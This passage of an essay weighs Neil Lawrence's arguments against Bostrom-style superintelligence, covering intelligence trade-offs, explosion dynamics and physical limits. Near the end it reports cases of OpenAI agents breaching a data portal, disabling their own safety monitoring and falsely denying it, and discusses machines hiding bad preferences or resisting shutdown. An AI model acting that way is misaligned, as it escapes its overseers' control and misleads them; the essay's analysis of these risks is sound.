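| B | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| C | 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| D | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Lawrence is right about A, B and C. They tie on an unweighted average, and whether A or C ranks higher depends on which category we care about. But D ranks first however we weight the categories. The many dimensions of intelligence and the intransitivity of comparisons between minds therefore do not rule out a superintelligence. They only make it harder to rank minds when none is ahead on everything.

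### When gaining one ability costs another

Lawrence had a better argument in a footnote to the 2016 essay. He took Bostrom's superintelligence to be a "dominating" intelligence, one that outperforms people in every respect. But if our abilities are connected, improving one might make another worse. Engineers call the set of best available compromises a Pareto front, where you can't gain on one measure without losing on another. If every card with a 4 in one category had to have a 1 in another, nobody could make card D.

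Lawrence also dislikes the idea of assembling a general intelligence from superhuman parts for this reason. When Koetsier suggested it, Lawrence compared it to Chitty Chitty Bang Bang, the flying car in the children's film. Designers can't simply add wings to a real car, because extra carrying capacity adds weight and spoils the aerodynamics.

In 2016, Lawrence said only that dominating human intelligence might be impossible, and that settling the question would take more precise definitions of intelligence and of our own abilities. Researchers would also have to show that as a machine improves at one ability, it reliably gets worse at another, and that more computing power or a better design does not remove the loss. A list of things that machines do badly would not be enough, because they may do them badly for lack of training or effort.

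They would also have to show that humans are on the front. Van designers still have to choose between speed and load, but a modern Transit is faster than Henry Ford's Model T and also carries more. Human brains run on about 20 watts and have to fit through the birth canal, and a data centre has neither restriction. A trade-off among brains might therefore be weak evidence of what a machine could do.

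Lawrence sees a trade-off between fast communication and human understanding. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, is one of the few technical papers to discuss it. The report cites his book for the idea that a high-bandwidth machine might never need to learn the coarse abstractions that people use to understand the world and one another. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give models at least some grasp of these abstractions, though they do not know if it is enough.

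One way to test Lawrence's trade-off would be to train otherwise identical systems with wide and narrow communication channels. If the systems with wide channels kept doing worse at understanding people, however much extra computing power they had, the trade-off would be real. The results so far tend to count against it. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, extra bandwidth helped the AI to change people's minds.

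### The abilities that confer power

Bostrom can answer the charge that he treats intelligence as a single quantity. His definition of superintelligence requires superiority in "virtually all domains of interest", so it already assumes many domains, and "virtually" allows some exceptions. A machine could be worse than a human at companionship or judging wine and still qualify.

Elsewhere in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom is as suspicious of a single score as Lawrence is. He imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, and says we would have no idea what it could do. It might just be a bundle of tricks for solving test questions. He therefore focuses on particular tasks and lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. He chooses these tasks because an agent that greatly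 excelled at them could gain power. He thinks a machine with only the first could use it to acquire the others.

This makes dominance unnecessary. A card that scores (4, 4, 1) does not dominate B or C, which both beat it in the third category, but it beats A, B and C by winning two categories each time. If the first two categories are hacking and strategy and the third is comforting a grieving friend, human superiority in the third will not stop a machine that wins the first two. Lawrence could be right that no intelligence will ever beat us at everything, and people could still lose control to one that beats us at the tasks on Bostrom's list.

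Lawrence's criticism applies better to Bostrom's account of the intelligence explosion. There, Bostrom treats intelligence as one quantity that rises over time, and he borrows Yudkowsky's diagram of the village idiot and Einstein.

One reply to the Chitty Chitty Bang Bang example is that a vehicle has to carry all its parts on every journey, but software does not. Someone who owns a Ferrari, a van and a bicycle can choose the right one for each trip, and owning the van does not slow the Ferrari down. Genewein and colleagues expect that AI systems will similarly be able to train a specialist copy, run as many instances as the work requires and halt them afterwards. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) likewise suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model.

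Even with a garage full of vehicles, someone has to pick the right one before the journey starts. Lawrence's planner and improviser show how hard that can be when nobody knows what the task will involve. But people have the same difficulty, and an experienced person may both plan and improvise better than a beginner.

### One number for many tasks

If the dispute is about how to combine many abilities, one answer is to take an average. In 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that does this over every task a computer could in principle simulate. Their formula can be written as

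Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment with its own rules and rewards, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The formula multiplies each expected reward by a weight that halves with every extra bit, then adds up the results. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10.

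Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use this measure to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, is at the far end, with the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly, so the researchers use the measure to guide thinking, not to grade real systems.

Genewein and colleagues point out that even AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, and that a more specialised program may beat it on a particular set of tests. AIXI is unbeatable only on the weighted average. This supports Lawrence's point about vehicles, because even the best possible general agent can lose to a specialist. But the point may not matter much, since an agent could lose to a different specialist in each environment and still be far better than any person in most of them.

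The weights are a more serious problem, because changing them can change who comes first, as with cards A and C. Legg and Hutter give more weight to environments that are simple to describe, which may not be the ones people care about. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours. They also mention that the choice of programming language for measuring simplicity can matter in practice.

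They set a standard for superintelligence so high that the weights would hardly matter. The machine would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a problem with the technology of 2010. It would have to do this on virtually all tasks, and perhaps ten times faster. In *What comes after AGI?*, a later essay for DeepMind's institute, Genewein (2026) again begins with a continuum of general intelligence, and says that what lies beyond AGI is becoming a matter for empirical research.

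Researchers already put AI models on a single scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues gave each model one number for its capability and each benchmark, or standard test, one number for its difficulty. They chose the numbers that best fitted the models' scores. They can then compare two models that were never run on the same test by using other models and tests that link them. Using this scale, they estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year.

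The index is evidence against Lawrence, at least for AI models. Models that do better on one test usually do better on others, so one number for each helps predict which will win. That would not be true if they were like cards A, B and C. But the index covers only abilities that someone has turned into a benchmark, and companies train their models in similar ways to do well on similar tests, which makes the models easier to rank. Lawrence complained to Koetsier that AI researchers build what intellectuals admire, such as chess and translation, and have little respect for the intelligence of an American football player like Patrick Mahomes, who can throw an accurate pass without looking at the receiver.

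### How general are today's models?

In a 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that AI already has general intelligence. They count a system as generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and they say that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Erika Johnson, of the University of California, San Diego, describes their three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, including gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues argue that the best models have reached the first two levels.

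The joke about the general vehicle does not apply to their notion of generality, because they do not require something to be best at every task, which no human is. A family car is slower than a Ferrari and carries less than a van, but it can manage most of the journeys people make, so it is fair to call it "general".

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran raised the strongest objection for Lawrence's purposes, which is that Chen and colleagues assume humans have general intelligence. They mention the view that nothing has it, call that view coherent and set it aside. Lawrence comes close to holding this view, since he thinks humans have many different intelligences and ranks none above the rest, so their commentary does not really answer him. Another commenter, Daniel Story, thought they were inconsistent about bodies because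 they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss motor control as inessential, which would exclude the physical skill of an athlete like Patrick Mahomes.

Gary Marcus objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not establish general intelligence, because each one tests a specific ability under controlled conditions. A model's score on a single benchmark can also depend on the software used to test it. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out the goal. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

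Both sides can use this result. Lawrence could say that the score describes a model in a particular setting, not the model alone, much as he says that intelligence belongs to a decision in its context. His opponents could say that engineers removed most of a weakness by changing the software around the model, so the weakness was not a necessary trade-off for the model's strengths.

Today's models are uneven. OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at some research tasks than at others, and Genewein and colleagues expect progress to stay uneven, with machines far better than people at some things and worse at others. They infer that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because it will count as general only when its weakest important abilities match people's. If so, the abilities on Bostrom's list of superpowers could reach a dangerous level while machines are still obviously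 worse than people at something else.

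## Do limits on intelligence rule out runaway improvement or loss of control?

A machine could start an intelligence explosion without beating people at everything, as long as it was good at improving machines and there was enough room left for improvement. Lawrence thinks this room is limited, and has argued so from the history of machine tools, the difficulty of forecasting and, since 2025, thermodynamics.

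### Tools that make better tools

In his 2016 essay, Lawrence pointed out that mechanical engineering has already had a singularity. Engineers built machines that could make other machines, working more precisely than any human hand. Nobody had reason to fear this "superprecision". It also had physical limits, because no lathe can cut metal with infinite precision. Lawrence expects self-improving AI to level off too, once it has exhausted whatever made its early gains possible.

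Lawrence is probably right that improvement will level off, but machine tools became far more precise than the human hand before they levelled off, and he conceded in the same essay that the limit on intelligence is probably far above human level too. His argument therefore counts only against an intelligence explosion that never ends, which Bostrom's superintelligence doesn't require.

### Infinite growth and very fast growth

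The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, works out when self-improvement would run to infinity and when it would only be very fast. He starts with an equation that economists often use:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the ability of AI systems, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, ability grows exponentially, like compound interest. If r is greater than 1, ability reaches infinity on a definite date.

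Ord discusses one model, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, that assumes AI can already do research as well as people. In this model, A is efficiency, meaning how much AI labour each unit of computing power provides, and the exponent is 1 + λ − β. The number λ is at most 1, and it is smaller if researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. The number β is larger if new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Growth is explosive if λ is greater than β. Lawrence is in effect predicting that β will eventually exceed λ, but we can't infer from machine tools how soon that would happen.

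Ord's stronger argument against infinite growth is that a real AI system takes time to build its successor, whereas the equation treats improvement as continuous. However much better each generation is, only a finite number will fit into a year unless the time each one takes shrinks quickly towards zero. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined this happening. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, they will then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could keep shortening the cycle. A new method of printing chips can take decades to develop, and a better training process months.

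But growth can be finite and still enormous. Suppose each generation of AI always takes three months to build and is twice as capable as the one before. After five years and 20 doublings, the machines would be about a million times more capable. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate as machines take over research, continue at a high exponential rate for a while and finally level off. Even if AI only sped up research tenfold, he notes, each year would bring a decade's progress, and society would have far less time to respond.

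Lawrence could object that A is the kind of single number he rejects. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* partly supports him, acknowledging that researchers have not agreed on what A should measure. Some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, a machine's average time between mistakes becomes infinite once it stops making them on a given set of tasks, though it may still be hopeless at others.

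### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

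A few days later, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). It calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

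Google DeepMind, by contrast, had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

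These reports conflict less than they seem to. An assistant that does half of a researcher's short tasks won't double the pace of research if everyone is waiting for a training run to finish. METR's figure shows faster progress at OpenAI, but it doesn't separate the contribution of AI researchers from other causes, such as more computing power. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long each cycle of improvement takes, which would be more informative. The evidence so far suggests that progress has not begun to level off, at least at OpenAI, but it doesn't establish that an explosion has begun.

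### How far ahead can anyone see?

Lawrence also argues that no intelligence can escape uncertainty. In 2017 he discussed a thought experiment by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined a mind that could predict the whole future. Such a mind would need a perfect model of nature, complete data about the present and enough computing power to work out the consequences. Laplace knew that nobody could have all three, and he offered probability as a way of coping without them.

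Small errors also grow. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of one metre, the error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when it is off by a kilometre. That takes about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. A rival who measures the starting position a thousand times more accurately starts with a one-millimetre error but gains only ten more days, and a millionfold improvement would gain 20. Lawrence is right that faster computers cannot do much about this limit.

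But a rival doesn't need to see the distant future to defeat us. A general who can see 20 days ahead has a large advantage over one who can see ten. Reacting quickly also helps, since a sailor who keeps adjusting the sails doesn't need to predict every gust. Lawrence's own example of exponential difficulty is the board game Go, which took machines about 20 years longer to master than chess because each turn offers about ten times as many moves. Machines mastered Go even though they still cannot calculate every possible game, because they only had to choose better moves than their opponents.

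Lawrence also uses uncertainty against Bostrom's forecasts. In 1865, Jules Verne correctly predicted that Americans would be the first to reach the Moon, but he sent them there with an enormous gun. Lawrence concludes that it is too early for detailed preparations against machines whose form nobody can foresee. But Verne still got the outcome right, and Bostrom's warning is mostly about the outcome.

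### Perpetual motion

In November 2025, Lawrence published a short essay, *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, which asks readers to imagine that in 1925, with cars already transforming society, every large manufacturer had invested heavily in being first to build one that needed no fuel. He suspects that the billions now going into superintelligence are the modern equivalent, and he calls the promise of superintelligence "just as silly". In a footnote, he narrows his target to a "superintelligence singularity". Lawrence (2026), in *Information and Intelligence*, a talk to a Cambridge student society that October, asked whether perpetual motion and superintelligence are impossible for the same reason.

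A perpetual motion machine would break the laws of thermodynamics. Under the second law, entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, never falls in an isolated system. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny demon that seemed to break this law. The demon guards a door between two boxes of gas and lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One box heats up and the other cools down, apparently without any work, and an engine could run on the temperature difference.

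One solution is that the demon has to keep track of the molecules and must eventually clear its memory. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Better engineering cannot lower this minimum, so any machine that erases information as it thinks must release heat.

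The energy required is tiny, however. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which at Landauer's limit is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits every second. Lawrence's higher estimate for the brain is 10^18 calculations a second. If each calculation combines two 64-bit numbers into one, it erases up to 64 bits, for a total of up to 6.4 × 10^19 bits a second. The limit would therefore allow about 100 times as much computing on the same power, or about 100,000 times as much using his lower estimate of 10^15 calculations a second.

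A data centre that draws a billion watts uses as much power as 50 million brains at 20 watts each. At Landauer's limit, it could do about 5 billion times as much computing as the higher estimate for one brain. Today's chips are far less efficient than that, and a billion times more computing need not mean a billion times more intelligence. But the energy limit doesn't rule out machines much more intelligent than people. The comparison with the fuelless car also fails, because the companies pursuing superintelligence expect to use vast amounts of energy.

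Lawrence is looking for a tighter limit in what he calls the inaccessible game. This is a mathematical model of a system that nobody outside can observe or influence. Its rules may not appeal to an external referee, an external clock or anything else beyond the system. The sum of the entropies of its separate parts stays constant, which gives the equation

I + H = C

where I measures how strongly the parts are correlated, H is the entropy of the whole system and C is the constant. For example, two fair coins have one bit of entropy each, so C is 2. If they are glued together so that they always match, one toss settles both, and I and H are both 1. If the glue gives way, the coins become independent, I falls to 0 and H rises to 2. Lawrence compares this to a ball rolling downhill, with correlation as the potential energy and disorder as the energy of motion. From these rules he derives behaviour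 that resembles thermodynamics, including a counterpart of Landauer's principle.

In *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, Lawrence told a Cambridge memorial meeting for the physicist David MacKay in March 2026 that he hoped to "deflate unrealistic promises about superintelligence". The game doesn't do so yet. Lawrence says that the work is unfinished and probably contains mistakes, and that the rest of it would fail if his rule about constant entropy were flawed. Even if the mathematics is sound, real AI systems are not sealed off, since they take in electricity and data and can run experiments. Being cut off from new data isn't always much of a handicap either. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and became better than any human by playing against itself.

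### The savant idiot

Even if physics allows machines far more capable than people, Lawrence disputes Bostrom's account of how they would behave. He accuses Bostrom of imagining a "savant idiot", a machine that is brilliant at everything except choosing what to use its abilities for. Even the simplest person, he says, balances many conflicting goals. On his view, a machine with one crude goal would be worse than us at something important, so it would not be superintelligent.

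Bostrom answers with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Lawrence's own definition also separates intelligence from the choice of goal. He calls a decision intelligent if it saves energy "in pursuit of a given task", which leaves open whether the task is worth doing. By that standard, a machine that makes paperclips with very little waste is highly intelligent. If Lawrence added good values to the definition, the machine would no longer qualify as superintelligent, but it would still be dangerous.

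Lawrence's second objection is that an intelligent machine would wait when it was uncertain. Bostrom's machine instead keeps making paperclips because it can never be quite sure that it has made a million. Lawrence cites the ancient Greek sceptic Aenesidemus, who recommended suspending judgement when in doubt, and says the mathematics of control supports this advice. When the outcome is uncertain, it is often better to wait for more information than to waste energy.

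How long a machine should wait before acting depends on the harm done by acting and the harm done by a mistake, as Lawrence acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose the paperclip machine calculates a one-in-a-billion chance that it has miscounted. If its goal doesn't count using up steel, energy or people as a loss, even that tiny chance is worth reducing. A machine whose goal did count those losses would stop, but somebody must have specified them correctly, which is the difficulty Bostrom was describing. Lawrence also complains that Bostrom misuses Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give a possibility zero probability at the outset. But a probability that starts above zero stays above zero unless the evidence rules the possibility out completely, and a machine with fallible sensors never gets such evidence.

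Uncertainty about what people want could be more useful. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that are unsure of our preferences and learn about them from our behaviour. If we reached for the off switch, such a machine would infer that it was doing something wrong and let us turn it off. Lawrence expects an intelligent machine to show similar caution, but Russell thinks engineers will have to design it in.

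Lawrence also says, from experience, that the objectives programmers give to learning systems are not much like final goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) agree, but this makes them more worried. They argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody chooses the preferences the systems end up with. In their analogy, evolution favoured human ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and has no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained machine to end up with similarly strange preferences, few of which would be best satisfied by keeping people alive.

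So a dangerous machine doesn't need a single crude goal, and Lawrence's objection to the savant idiot doesn't apply to this version of the argument. The comparison with evolution is open to question, because evolution couldn't inspect a brain or correct a mistake before the next generation, whereas developers can test a model and retrain it. How much this helps depends on whether they can detect wrong preferences in a machine clever enough to hide them.

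### When agents don't hold back

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Fortune, October 2026). In June, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

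These agents were not superintelligent, and the cases don't establish that any of them had a lasting goal of its own or could have resisted a determined attempt to shut it down. The 19 cases also don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents did without trouble. But they are still awkward for Lawrence, because he expects intelligence to suspend judgement when, for example, an agent isn't sure whether it may switch off its monitoring, and these agents went ahead.

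### What Lawrence fears instead

Lawrence is more afraid of systems that need no great intelligence. He calls them System Zero, building on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, our fast, unconscious thinking, and System 2, our slow, deliberate thinking. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt compares System 1 to an elephant and System 2 to a rider who thinks he is in charge. Lawrence puts System Zero underneath the elephant. It runs experiments on millions of people to find out what makes them click, then gives them more of it. If people click on articles that confirm their prejudices, their feeds fill with such articles, although nobody planned this and many of these readers would like to be less prejudiced.

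Lawrence sees privacy as the main defence. People are free partly because they can keep some of their motives to themselves, and software that can predict them from their data takes this away. In 2016, he thought governments could steer AI by reforming the rules on personal data, because AI breakthroughs depended on that data. That would work less well now. As Ord notes, much recent progress comes from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and this needs no private data.

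In September 2026, after what it called "a slew of doomsday headlines", the Health Foundation, a British charity, had Lawrence on its podcast for an episode called *Should we worry about AI in health care?* Some of his own worries began in health care. In *Skin in the game*, a podcast interview for the investment firm Hg, he recalls that the British government handled a plan to digitise patients' records so badly that he realised the people in charge had not thought deeply about the technology.

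Lawrence told Hg that a machine may make a better decision than a person but can never be accountable for it, because it has nothing to lose. He also worries about scale. When he visited Facebook years ago, its engineers were making weekly updates to a site with almost a billion users, and he thinks no company, however well-intentioned, can foresee all the consequences of that. He is also concerned about the power of a few companies, and BBC's *The Life Scientific* reported in August 2025 that he urges scepticism about "the digital oligarchy".

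Lawrence presents System Zero as an alternative to the fear of a sentient machine whose goals conflict with ours. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require sentience, and System Zero looks a lot like a small example of what worries him. Its designers wanted to please customers but gave it a target that was easier to measure, such as clicks, and it hits that target in ways that harm customers. Lawrence writes that System Zero is "aligned" with what we want and not with what we aspire to. It is also a savant idiot, extremely good at steering people without taking account of where they end up. If such a system already exists, Lawrence can't easily argue that great ability rules out a crude goal.

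The two fears differ in who has the power. System Zero makes money for companies, and a government willing to confront them can order them to change it or switch it off. Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear a machine that would understand such an order and prevent anyone from carrying it out.

In the 2017 paper, Lawrence recommended teaching the public how privacy protects freedom, studying our own biases so that machines can respect them, and building machines that can explain their decisions in terms we understand. Such explanations would help against both dangers if they were true. The OpenAI agent that weakened its monitoring gave a false explanation in plain English.
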